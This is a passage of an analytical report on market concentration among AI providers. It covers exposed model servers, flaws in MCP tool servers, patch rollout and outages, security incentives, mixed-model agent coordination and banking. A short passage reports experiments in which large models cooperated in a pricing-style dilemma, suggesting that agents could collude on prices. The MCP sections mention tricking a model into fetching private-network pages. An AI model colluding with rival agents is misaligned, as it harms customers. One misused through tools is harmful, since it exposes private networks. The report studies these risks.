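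Other counts are much higher than LeakIX's. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that a scan by SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys found 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, 48 percent of which could call tools. An intruder on a server that can call tools may be able to run code or fetch data as well as generate text. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* describes a newer flaw that lets attackers steal data from a server's memory with three requests and no password. Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1. The 300,000 in the title is the number of servers that outsiders can reach, some of which may already have had the fix.

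### Connectors that nobody updates

The example may assume that fixes in a fragmented field are written faster than they are. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 flaws in 45 open-source MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Maintainers fixed 41 of the flaws, an average of 37.3 days after the first public report. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended. Maintainers had replied about nine of these without fixing them and had not responded about the other three. If a fix took 37 days to write and half the remaining unpatched installations were then updated every 30 days, average exposure would be about 81 days.

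Four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable. Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text, originally checked only that the requested address wasn't empty, so an attacker could trick a model into using it to fetch pages on a private network. The maintainer restricted the server to public web addresses, but a user then pointed out that the new check was easy to get around.

Some flaws need fixes in many connectors. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 24 confirmed flaws in servers, in the client software that connects agents to servers, and in the development kits used to build both. When a development kit has a flaw, everyone who used the kit may have to release a new version before their own users can update.

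*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 17,190 servers whose entries led to a usable GitHub address, 2,548 pointed to code that was no longer available there, so it is unclear who would fix them. Automated scans of 14,353 servers, corrected for false alarms, suggested that about 7.6 percent had a serious weakness, and a server's popularity was a poor guide to its safety.

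Developers publish some MCP servers as packages for users to install and host others themselves. A developer who hosts a server can fix it for everyone immediately, as a large model provider can, but can also change what it does without telling users. Kraishan found silent changes to what was advertised for 40.6 percent of servers with more than one published version, such as a rewritten description under the same name. In 370 cases, the address had moved to a different host. These servers were also more likely to have serious weaknesses. Kraishan recommends pinning, where the agent's software accepts only a version its owner has approved. Pinning can delay a needed fix, as a cooldown on new library versions can. The registry also doesn't record versions of the tools themselves.

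Some weaknesses come from how a server is set up, so updating its software doesn't fix them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, a standard way to check a caller's permissions. The owners of those without it would have to change how they set up access, even if they ran the latest software. Of the confirmed servers, 41.6 percent disappeared within three days. This turnover removes flaws along with the servers, but it also makes it hard to warn owners or measure how quickly they apply fixes.

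### When the fix causes an outage

A provider that can send a fix to everyone in seconds can also send a mistake that quickly. In early December 2025, a critical flaw became public in React Server Components, software that many websites use. Cloudflare could filter traffic to block attacks on customers' sites that had not yet installed the fix. Protecting thousands of customers who are slow to update is one of the strongest advantages of a hub. The filter needed to examine more of each request to block these attacks, so Cloudflare's engineers began raising the limit on how much it could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

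Cloudflare's engineers rolled out this change gradually, and it did no harm, according to Cloudflare (2025). But an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. On 5 December, engineers turned the tool off through a different system, which sends settings to all servers within seconds. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, the new setting triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The setting had reached the whole network within a minute, two minutes before automatic alerts led engineers to declare an incident. Servers running the newer software were unaffected, so the damage was smaller than if every server had run the older version.

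Such accidents could become more common because AI is finding flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If each fix independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage would be 0.6 percent with 60 fixes a month and about 11 percent with 1,200. Haste may also make each fix riskier. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

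*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a likely example of security fixes causing an outage. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install fixes. On 17 November, an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after the agency patched them. Several companies also had outages that month, but the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked. It isn't known how many resulted from security fixes.

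The agency's outage also shows that organisations that install their own patches can still break their systems. But they usually install at different times, so early users can warn the rest. Slow updating can therefore protect some people from faulty patches, even though it leaves them exposed to old flaws for longer.

### Releasing fixes in stages

A central provider can get the same protection by deliberately releasing a fix in stages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the company already did this for new software. Employees receive it first, then a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If errors rise at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version. Cloudflare had let changes to settings skip these stages so that they could take effect instantly. After two large outages in three weeks, it decided such speed was rarely necessary.

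Staging a fix adds little delay compared with the delays in a fragmented field. Suppose the central service finishes its fix on day 10, gives it to 1 percent of users that day, and extends it to 10 percent on day 11 and to everyone on day 12. Average exposure rises by 0.09 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.89 days, to about 11.9 days. If the fix is faulty and the fault appears within a day, it affects 1 percent of users instead of all of them. Cloudflare's December fault appeared almost immediately, so hour-long stages could have caught it and would have delayed a fix by less than two hours on average.

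By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most of its internal configuration changes in stages. Its systems also keep using old settings when they can't read new ones. One of its services went through the staged process more than 50 times in a week, so staged updates can still be frequent. Because free customers get changes first, they run a greater risk from faulty updates, and the most important customers wait longest for fixes.

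According to Cloudflare (2026), the transition itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026, when a change that automated a risky manual task as part of the same safety programme went wrong. Staging can also miss faults that take a long time to appear. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer.

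Releasing fixes in stages is safer for hosted services than for software that customers install. Attackers can't easily inspect a change on a provider's own servers, but they can download a new version of a library, work out what it fixes, and use that knowledge against people still waiting for the update. For a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, even a day's delay may be too long. Such flaws are a small minority. The Straits Times cites a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363. If providers could reliably identify those in time, they could rush out about one fix in 73 and test the rest properly.

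## Does dominance strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest in security?

How quickly a provider can fix a flaw depends partly on how much it has already spent on finding and repairing flaws. Large providers can afford to spend more on this than small ones, but they may have less reason to.

Firms differ enormously in how much they can spend on security. The median firm in one Italian survey spent €4,530 on cybersecurity, about 15 percent of a typical worker's annual wage, according to *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025). *Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) puts JPMorgan's security budget at roughly $600 million a year, with 3,000 staff.

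### Who benefits from security spending

Suppose a provider serves half of all agents, and a security measure costing $3 million a year would lower its annual chance of a serious breach from 10 to 5 percent. The table shows who would benefit, both for this provider and for one a fifth of its size.

| Who bears the loss | Loss from a breach at the large provider | Yearly benefit of the measure | Yearly benefit at the small provider |
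|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | $20 million | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Its customers | $50 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Other people | $30 million | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $100 million | $5 million | $1 million |

The measure prevents more harm than it costs at the large provider, but not at the small one if it costs the same $3 million there. But the large provider itself saves only $1 million, so it has no reason to pay for the measure unless its customers reward it. If customers can see the improvement and would pay its full value to them, the provider gains up to $3.5 million and the measure is worth buying. The measure isn't worth buying if customers can't leave or can't tell a secure provider from an insecure one.

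Even when customers are attentive, the provider can ignore harm to other people, such as shoppers whose addresses leak from a shop's agent. If the measure cost $4 million, the provider would reject it, although it would still prevent $5 million of harm. The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-scoring company, may have affected nearly everyone in the United States with a credit score. Equifax sells its reports mainly to lenders, so most of these people had never chosen the company and couldn't take their business elsewhere.

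Large providers have a stronger incentive to repair things that everyone uses. If a $2 million fix to a shared software library would save all providers together $10 million, a provider with half the market might save $5 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole fix. Ten equal providers might save only $1 million each, so each might wait for another to pay.

### Competing for users who can leave

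In 2003, security experts including Daniel Geer and Bruce Schneier warned that a dominant software company has less incentive to make its product secure. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) examines this claim by modeling firms that give their product away and earn a fixed amount per user, as browser makers do through search advertising.

Each firm chooses a level of security, at a cost proportional to the square of that level. A share *B* of all users are captive and stay with their firm whatever it does. The others divide themselves among the firms in proportion to security, so a firm that is twice as secure as its only rival attracts two-thirds of them. In equilibrium, each of *n* firms chooses a security level proportional to

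√((1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)/*n*²)

| Number of firms | Security with no captive users | Security if half of users are captive | Total security spending as a share of revenue, no captive users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 45% |

A monopolist spends nothing on security because it already has every user. In a market with two firms, a firm that improves its security by 10 percent gains about 2.4 percentage points of the market. With ten firms, the same improvement gains only 0.9 points, so each firm spends less.

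The last column shows why spending is a poor measure of security. Ten firms together spend 80 percent more than two, but their users get 40 percent less security, because each firm pays separately for the same kind of protection.

Captive users can matter as much as the number of firms. If 64 percent of users are captive, two firms choose a security level of 0.30, the same level that ten firms choose when no users are captive. Captive users shrink the pool that all the firms compete for, so every firm chooses the same lower level, whichever firm has the captive users. The model therefore doesn't predict that a dominant firm will be less secure than its smaller rivals.

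The result that a monopolist spends nothing on security also depends on two strong assumptions, that a breach costs the firm nothing and that users never give up the product altogether. A real monopolist would spend something to avoid repair bills and lawsuits.

### What happened with browsers

*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examines this question using browser patches released from 2009 to 2018. Browser companies fixed flaws faster when the market was more concentrated, but the effect was weaker for a very dominant company.

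The 2017 draft uses 586 cases from 2007 to 2016. Most came from programmes that pay researchers for previously unknown flaws and then notify the browser company. On average, a fix was released 100 days after that notice. With one competitor fewer, the fix came about 5 days sooner. A 1,000-point rise in the HHI went with a fix 9 to 11 days sooner. The market had between four and eight significant browsers during this period, so the data can't show what a monopolist would do.

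The evidence on dominance is weaker. By one statistical method, losing a competitor made companies with at least 40 percent of the market take about 21 percent longer to release a fix, while other companies took 7 percent less time. A second method found an effect in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. The first method's results also call for caution because they implied that severe flaws took longer to fix, contrary to most of the draft's other estimates.

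About three-quarters of the cases involved Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the study mostly shows how one company's speed changed as its market changed. Jo adjusted for a steady trend over time, but Microsoft may have had other reasons to speed up or slow down in particular years.

Other factors seem to affect the speed of fixes more than the number of competitors does. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released fixes about 25 days sooner than Microsoft after adjustment for the type and severity of the flaw. When a flaw became public within the research programme's usual deadline, the fix came about 50 days sooner. Some of that difference probably reflects early fixes leading to early publication, because the programmes also publish a flaw once a fix is out. But even if deadline pressure caused only a fifth of the difference, that would match the effect of losing two competitors.

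### When rivals have the same flaw

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares how long companies took to fix flaws that affected many companies' products with how long they took to fix flaws that affected only a few. Companies released fixes faster when direct competitors had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets had it.

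An earlier workshop version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition brought a fix forward by 52 days on average, because users compare rival suppliers and punish slow ones. It attributed another 24 days to the threat of disclosure, since one company's fix can reveal a shared flaw to attackers.

A company with 10 percent higher sales of a product also released its fix about 2.5 days sooner. If that relationship holds for larger differences, a company with twice the sales would be about 18 days faster. This fits the argument that large suppliers are better able to invest in security or have more customers to protect.

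Both sets of results can be right because the studies measured different kinds of competition. Jo counted the companies in a market, while Arora and colleagues counted the companies affected by the same flaw. Two dominant browser companies that use the same library are in a concentrated market, yet each can still embarrass the other by fixing a shared flaw first. In Jo's model, too, security is highest with two firms. A second firm gives users an alternative, but adding many more mainly reduces what each firm gains from investing in security.

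Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003, whereas Jo studied free browsers in later years. For AI, the combined evidence suggests that a few providers whose customers can compare them may have stronger incentives to invest in security than either a monopolist or dozens of tiny suppliers, but it doesn't show how many providers would be best.

### When customers pay

Most agents' owners pay for the AI models they use, so an economic model of free browsers may be a poor guide. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) compares firms that charge a price with firms that earn their money from advertising. It assumes that attackers prefer larger targets and that some customers understand security while others ignore it.

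When two firms compete on price, both spend too little on security. One reason is that customers bear part of the loss from a breach. The other is that better security lowers the firms' profits, which gives each a reason to keep its security low. A firm that wins more customers becomes a more attractive target, which puts off customers who care about security and limits how many a price cut can win. Better security weakens that limit, so rivals compete harder on price and profits fall.

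The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case in which a breach costs the firm 1 unit and half of customers understand security. Security is the share of flaws the firm fixes.

| Total loss to the firm's customers from a breach | Security that firms choose | Best level for society | Successful attacks, compared with the best level | Fine per breach that would produce the best level |
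|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 2.5 times as many | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 4 times as many | 2.25 |

When customers have more to lose, the firms should invest more in security, but they invest less. A fine equal to the customers' loss would not be enough to correct this, because the firms would still want to avoid a price war. Fines can also end up much smaller than first announced. Brolley and colleagues report a £183.4 million fine against British Airways over a data breach, but that was the amount announced in 2019, and the final fine in 2020 was £20 million.

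In this model, a monopolist that charges a price can choose the best level of security, because customers will pay more for a safer service. Jo's monopolist, which can't charge for security, chooses none. Whether a monopoly neglects security therefore depends heavily on whether it can earn money from improving it.

By contrast, competition makes firms funded by advertising spend more on security, sometimes too much, because they want as many users as possible and can't compete by cutting prices. This doesn't explain why the two empirical studies differ, because Jo found faster fixes in more concentrated markets for free browsers, where, according to this model, competition should help. De Cornière and Taylor describe the evidence as mixed.

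### Safer but worse for customers

A more secure monopoly can still be a bad deal for its customers. In the model by Brolley and colleagues, a client sends assets through one or two financial platforms and offers each a fee, paid only if the transaction succeeds. The platforms then choose how much to spend on security, and an attacker chooses how hard to attack each one. If an attack succeeds, the client loses part of its assets, but the platform loses only its fee.

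The client's dislike of a loss grows with the square of the amount stolen, like the harm curve with *a* = 2 in the earlier outage examples. Splitting assets between two platforms therefore helps the client even if the expected theft stays the same. Competition between the platforms also keeps fees lower.

The next table applies the model to two equal platforms and an attacker who can steal half of whatever a breached platform holds. It gives the client's assets relative to each platform's initial security.

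| | Assets of 7, one platform | Assets of 7, two platforms | Assets of 12, one platform | Assets of 12, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach at each platform | 7% | 0% | 25% | 28% |
| Fee as a share of the assets | 113% | 56% | 175% | 88% |

With assets of 7, two platforms are both safer and cheaper. With assets of 12, the single platform is slightly safer, but the client still prefers two because the fee is half as high and the chance that both are breached is about 8 percent, compared with a 25 percent chance that a breach of the single platform exposes everything.

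These fees are unrealistically high for a financial service. Under the model's formulas, a single platform is safer than two only when its fee is at least half the value of the assets. The model therefore shows how lower fees and split exposure can outweigh a small difference in security, but not how large these effects are in practice. It also assumes that the client can divide its assets. A shop that needs an AI model at every step of a refund can't get the same benefit by using a different provider for each step.

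Brolley and colleagues show that if a regulator broke up the monopoly and required the new platforms to spend a minimum amount on security, clients would be better off and breaches would not increase. They also warn against letting competing platforms share a security system, since one successful attack could expose everyone's assets.

Clients in this model can judge how secure a platform will be. If real clients could too, security might limit concentration without a regulator. Attackers prefer large targets, so a growing provider would have to cut its price to make up for the added risk, and smaller rivals would keep more customers. Arce similarly argues that security can allow rival platforms to coexist where one might otherwise take the whole market. But if a large provider's better defences more than offset the extra attacks, customers who can see the risk will move to it even faster.

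### How captive are AI customers?

None of these studies covers AI providers. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that people use several AI products, whereas browser users tended to stay with one. That suggests that fewer customers are captive and that providers are under more pressure to be secure. About half of the businesses on Ramp that paid for AI in October 2026 paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, so many already have an account with a rival.

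A customer can have an account with another provider and still struggle to switch. The Pentagon had several other suppliers and still needed seven months to replace Claude. A customer may be free to choose any provider for a new agent but almost unable to move an existing one, because its prompts and tests took months to develop.

Under Jo's formula, making switching easier could affect security more than changing the number of providers. With three providers and half of customers captive, each provider's security is 0.33. Going from three providers to two would raise it to 0.35, while letting all the captive customers switch would raise it to 0.47.

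Chan and colleagues also note that each use of an AI model costs the provider money, while an extra browser user costs almost nothing. A provider's gain from winning a customer is the revenue minus the cost of computing. If it loses money on heavy users, it will lose more by attracting them with better security, at least until prices rise or costs fall.

Competition could also discourage security work that delays a release. If a provider holds back a new model for a month to repair a flaw, customers who can leave may switch to a rival's newer model. A provider with many captive customers can delay with less risk of losing business, but it also has less reason to spend money on security. Which effect is stronger depends on whether customers care more about security or about having the latest model.

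### Contracts and promises

Customers who can't judge a provider's security can't reward good security, even if they are free to leave. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2022), a Bank of Canada working paper, models firms whose clients can't observe what they spend on protection. In the model, the firms spend too little, and a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum or by making the firms bear more of their clients' losses.

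A contract can also shift losses to the provider, but a liability cap limits the effect. In the example at the start of this section, a breach cost customers $50 million, and the security measure halved the 10 percent chance of a breach. If the contract made the provider pay for all of that loss, the measure would save the provider $3.5 million a year, more than the $3 million cost. If the contract capped the provider's payments at $10 million in total, the measure would save it only $1.5 million a year, and the provider would not buy the measure.

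A service guarantee usually gives customers a partial refund when uptime falls below a promised level. This gives the provider a reason to stay online, but the refund may be tiny compared with the business a customer loses. An uptime guarantee also doesn't cover a model that stays online but gives wrong answers or leaks data. Providers could even respond to it by moving engineers from security to uptime.

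Neither spending nor a published commitment shows that a provider has become safer. In 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but it had three more quality problems the following spring. LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, but the new system still published the attackers' code in October 2026.

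## Does a mixture of models make agents worse at working together?

Using several providers can also cause failures because agents misunderstand each other, even when every agent is running and competent. Suppose a parcel goes missing, and the shop's refund agent must settle the claim with the courier's agent. If they run on different models, they may interpret the instruction "settle this quickly" differently, with one offering money at once and the other asking for proof. The shop's agent may write 03/04 for 3 April, and the courier's agent may read it as 4 March. One may send an amount in pence to a tool that expects pounds. Each may assume that the other will pay the customer.

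People who worry about model diversity expect such failures to become more common as the number of providers grows, because two copies of one model would be more likely than two different models to make the same assumptions.

### Two small games

The date problem is a coordination game. Each agent picks a convention without asking the other, and both gain only if they pick the same one. Each cell lists the payoff to the shop's agent first and the payoff to the courier's agent second.

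| | Courier's agent puts the day first | Courier's agent puts the month first |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's agent puts the day first | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shop's agent puts the month first | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two agents that always choose the same convention will always succeed, whichever one it is. Real models are less consistent. Suppose model A puts the day first in dates 90 percent of the time, model B does so 20 percent of the time, and each agent chooses independently. Two copies of A then match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

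Deciding which agent pays the customer is the reverse problem. If both pay, the customer gets the money twice, and if neither pays, the customer gets nothing. Suppose agent A pays 90 percent of the time and agent B pays 20 percent of the time.

| Pair | Success when choices must match | Success when choices must differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of A | 82% | 18% |
| Two copies of B | 68% | 32% |
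| One of each | 26% | 74% |

If the two models' probabilities are *a* and *b*, the mixed pair does worse than the average of the two same-model pairs by (*a* − *b*)² in the first game and better by the same amount in the second. The difference here is 49 percentage points. A rule such as "the shop always pays" removes the second problem, because the agents then only have to follow the same rule.

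Experiments show a similar split. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played about 53,000 games. Knowing that they were copies helped them when they had to choose alike and hurt them when they had to choose differently. *Theory of Scene* (2026) paired a Qwen model with a copy of itself, with a Gemma model from another company, and with a weaker Qwen model. All the standard methods it tested worked better with the Gemma partner than with the copy. The weaker Qwen also behaved differently from its partner, but it did not significantly improve the results.

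Copies of the same model don't always make the same choices. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) had teams of identical agents resolve conflicts over goals without discussing them. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90 percent of conflicts in the first round, but with the other two, both Llama models, they agreed on only 71 and 61 percent.

### A different partner or a weaker one?

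Replacing one of two strong agents with a weak one makes the team both mixed and weaker. To separate the two effects, researchers often compare a mixed team's result with the average result of single-model teams built from the same models. This comparison can mislead. Suppose a strong agent does its part correctly 90 percent of the time and a weak one 50 percent, and they never misunderstand each other.

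| Task | Two strong agents | Two weak agents | Average of the two pairs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must do their part | 81% | 25% | 53% | 45% |
| Either one is enough | 99% | 75% | 87% | 95% |

The mixed pair is 8 points below the average on one task and 8 points above it on the other, although mixing has no effect of its own in this example.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents half the facts for 32 kinds of puzzle and let them talk. They paired each of three strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1-nano, and ran each puzzle 50 times in each order. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and mixed-pair scores are averaged over both orders.

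| Strong model | Paired with itself | GPT-4.1-nano paired with itself | Average | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The weak partner lowered the strong model's score by 0.08 to 0.20, but every mixed pair did better than the average. The puzzles probably resemble tasks where one good agent is enough, since a strong model can do most of the reasoning once its partner has passed on the facts. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano, both from OpenAI, did no better together than the Claude and DeepSeek pairs, though one pair isn't enough to rule out an advantage from sharing a provider.

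*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a survival game for teams of three. The game's coordination tasks require two or three agents to act at the same moment or in quick succession. Five mixed teams played 10 games each, and a sixth played 20. On coordination tasks, all six scored below the average for single-model teams of the same models. The average gap was 3.3 percentage points, about a third of the single-model teams' average score of 9.6 percent of available points. The mixed teams scored 1.1 points higher on the other tasks, but their total was 0.8 points lower.

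Some of the loss on coordination may come from unequal skill among the models, because these tasks fail if any participant fails. Which model played which role also mattered. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0 percent on coordination with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6 percent after the three models swapped roles. That difference is larger than the average loss from mixing models. Tessera and colleagues call their mixed-team results initial evidence.

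The fairest comparison is *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which divided coding work between a planner that reads the requirements, an executor that writes the code and a verifier that judges it. *TeamBench* tested all 27 ways of filling these roles with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 75 runs each. The all-Claude, all-Gemini and all-GPT teams passed 22.7, 13.3 and 18.7 percent of their runs, an average of 18.2 percent. The 24 mixed teams averaged about 17.4 percent. Each model fills each role equally often in both groups, so neither group has stronger models on average, and the 0.8-point gap could easily be chance.

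The best mixed team passed 26.7 percent of its runs and cost about half as much as the all-Claude team. But the best of 24 noisy results would look impressive even if mixing made no difference, and the teams' ranking changed greatly when the researchers repeated the runs.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest sign that mixing models can itself do harm. Two agents, each with an incomplete map, had to agree on a route through a maze. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini did worse together than even the weaker of the two did with a copy of itself, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result. However, Claude Sonnet 4 did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and with GPT-4.1, than any of these three models did with a copy of itself, although the margin was within the statistical uncertainty.

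Same-model pairs were also less likely to disagree at all, with odds 0.60 times those of mixed pairs. If half of mixed pairs disagreed, about 38 percent of same-model pairs would. Agreeing more often helps only if the agents are right. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok-3-mini asked it to compare maps again, and Gemini recognised its mistake. Another copy of Gemini that made the same mistake might not have objected.

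### Identical agents fail too

Agents running on the same model can coordinate very badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of identical agents on 652 tasks that involved adding two features to the same program. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. The agents left questions unanswered, broke promises and misjudged what their partner was doing.

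Better organisation more than doubled the success rate of a pair of agents without any change of model. *Relic* (2026) reports that, on 47 of these tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded at 26, two working together at 13, and two working under a system for organising teams at 28. Teamwork remains hard for newer models. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), teams running on GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 35.2 percent of software problems, and teams on Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 20.8 percent.

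Agents can also learn habits that work only with their own copies. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) studied a two-player cooking game. Some of the programs had been trained with an older method, in which they played with copies of themselves. On one kitchen layout, these programs scored 172 points with their own copy but only 36 with a program from a separate run of the same method.

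Recent models largely avoided this problem when the researchers asked them to write programs that would play well with unfamiliar partners. On the same layout, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 200 with copies of themselves and 196 with programs from other Fable runs. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together, and the best pair of models was GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. But when the researchers asked only for a high score with a copy of the same program, the more capable models wrote programs that lost more points with unfamiliar partners. A provider that tests its agents only with each other could therefore make them worse at working with other providers' agents.

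### When agents agree too easily

In a market, choosing alike can be dangerous. Suppose each provider's model has a 10 percent chance of recommending a sale on any given day, independently of the others, and every agent using that model follows the recommendation. In the market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the probability that at least half of all agents sell on a given day is 10.9 percent. With ten equal providers, it is 0.16 percent. The benefit of diversity shrinks if different companies' models also give the same advice, as they did in *Unanimously Bullish*.

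*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites research on negotiation in which agents with similar training settled on similar strategies. Its own experiments found that stronger models can make a group worse off when resources are limited.

Agents could also collude. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For two rival sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on this game and three others, with 10 runs for each combination of players, game and prompt style. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models cooperated every time, both with copies of themselves and with each other. When one player was a small model with 8 billion parameters, both players nearly always defected.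 Letting the models reason step by step weakened both patterns.

The small model would work badly in a team, but it might keep prices down as a rival seller. Different large models still cooperated with each other, so diversity of providers may not prevent collusion. But an abstract game is weak evidence about real pricing, since a model that cooperates in a textbook dilemma might still refuse to fix prices.

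### Can agents share a protocol instead of a model?

A protocol that requires dates in the form year-month-day solves the first game for every model. MCP and A2A similarly standardise how agents call tools and exchange messages. They don't settle what "quickly" means or who pays for a lost parcel unless someone writes a rule. Davidson and colleagues argue that no fixed protocol can cover every situation, and that nobody can force all agent owners to use one. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that agents in teams communicate in ordinary language, which is open to interpretation. In the maze experiment, two copies of Grok-3 got lost because one gave the row first and the other gave the column first.

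Written conventions can cover behavior as well as formats, and they help most when the partner follows them too. In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by models with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points out of 25 without a description of the conventions and 20.25 with one, which closed 87 percent of the gap to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot average. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.42 to 18.54. With bots trained on records of human games, however, Fable's score was slightly lower with the description (18.17) than without it (19.34).

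Agents can also agree on conventions as they go. In the mazes, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 opens by defining the coordinates and asking for the missing information. Sun and colleagues told agents to base their claims on known facts, question their partner, combine both views and recheck the answer. These instructions recovered about 38 percent of the performance that same-model pairs had lost relative to a single agent with all the facts.

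A dominant protocol does become a limited kind of hub. Companies can compete to build software for it, but they all inherit any flaw in its rules, and changing those rules is difficult. If half of all agents adopt an incompatible new version and agents meet at random, half of all meetings are between agents using different versions. Supporting both versions avoids this, but may let attackers keep exploiting the old flaw. Still, agents that share only a protocol can run on different models and clouds, so they avoid many of the shared failures that come with using the same provider.

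### From pairs to populations

Concentration reduces misunderstandings only slightly, because agents in a concentrated market still often meet agents from other providers. If agents meet at random, 62 percent of meetings are mixed, meaning between agents from different providers, in the market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, compared with 90 percent in the market with ten equal providers. If mixing lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points, the average loss is 1.9 points in the first market and 2.7 in the second. Even this small difference is uncertain, because nobody knows how much mixing actually lowers the success rate or how often agents meet others on the same model.

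The experiments with mixed teams used only two or three agents, and their results may not apply to larger groups. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, models that did well in two-player games didn't always do well in teams. Experiments with small groups can show how a misunderstanding arises, such as a mix-up of rows and columns, but not how common it will be among millions of agents. Firms that deal with each other every day can find and fix such problems, and useful conventions can spread. But one misread delivery date can delay a whole chain of suppliers, which a two-agent experiment would miss.

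Very large groups of agents can work together. Chirra and colleagues mention that about 10,000 agents collaborated on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But those agents shared a goal and were organised by one company, while the shop and the courier each want the other to pay for the lost parcel.

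## What can be learned from concentrated banking systems?

Economists have argued for decades over whether a country is safer with a few large banks or many small ones. As with AI agents, one failure can hit many customers at once and spread to other firms, but economists have far more failures to study. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) counts 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017.

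### Why large banks might be safer, or riskier

A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans and pay less on deposits. The extra profit is a buffer against bad loans and gives the bank more to lose. Suppose a gamble earns a bank $60 million half the time and bankrupts it the other half, with deposit insurance covering what it owes depositors. The owners expect to gain $30 million, minus half the value of the future profits that bankruptcy would destroy. If those profits are worth $100 million, the gamble costs the owners $20 million on average. If competition has cut those profits to $40 million, the gamble earns the owners $10 million on average, so they have a reason to take it.

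Large banks can also lend to more regions and industries, so a local slump hurts them less. And a supervisor with five banks to watch can examine each more closely than one with five hundred.

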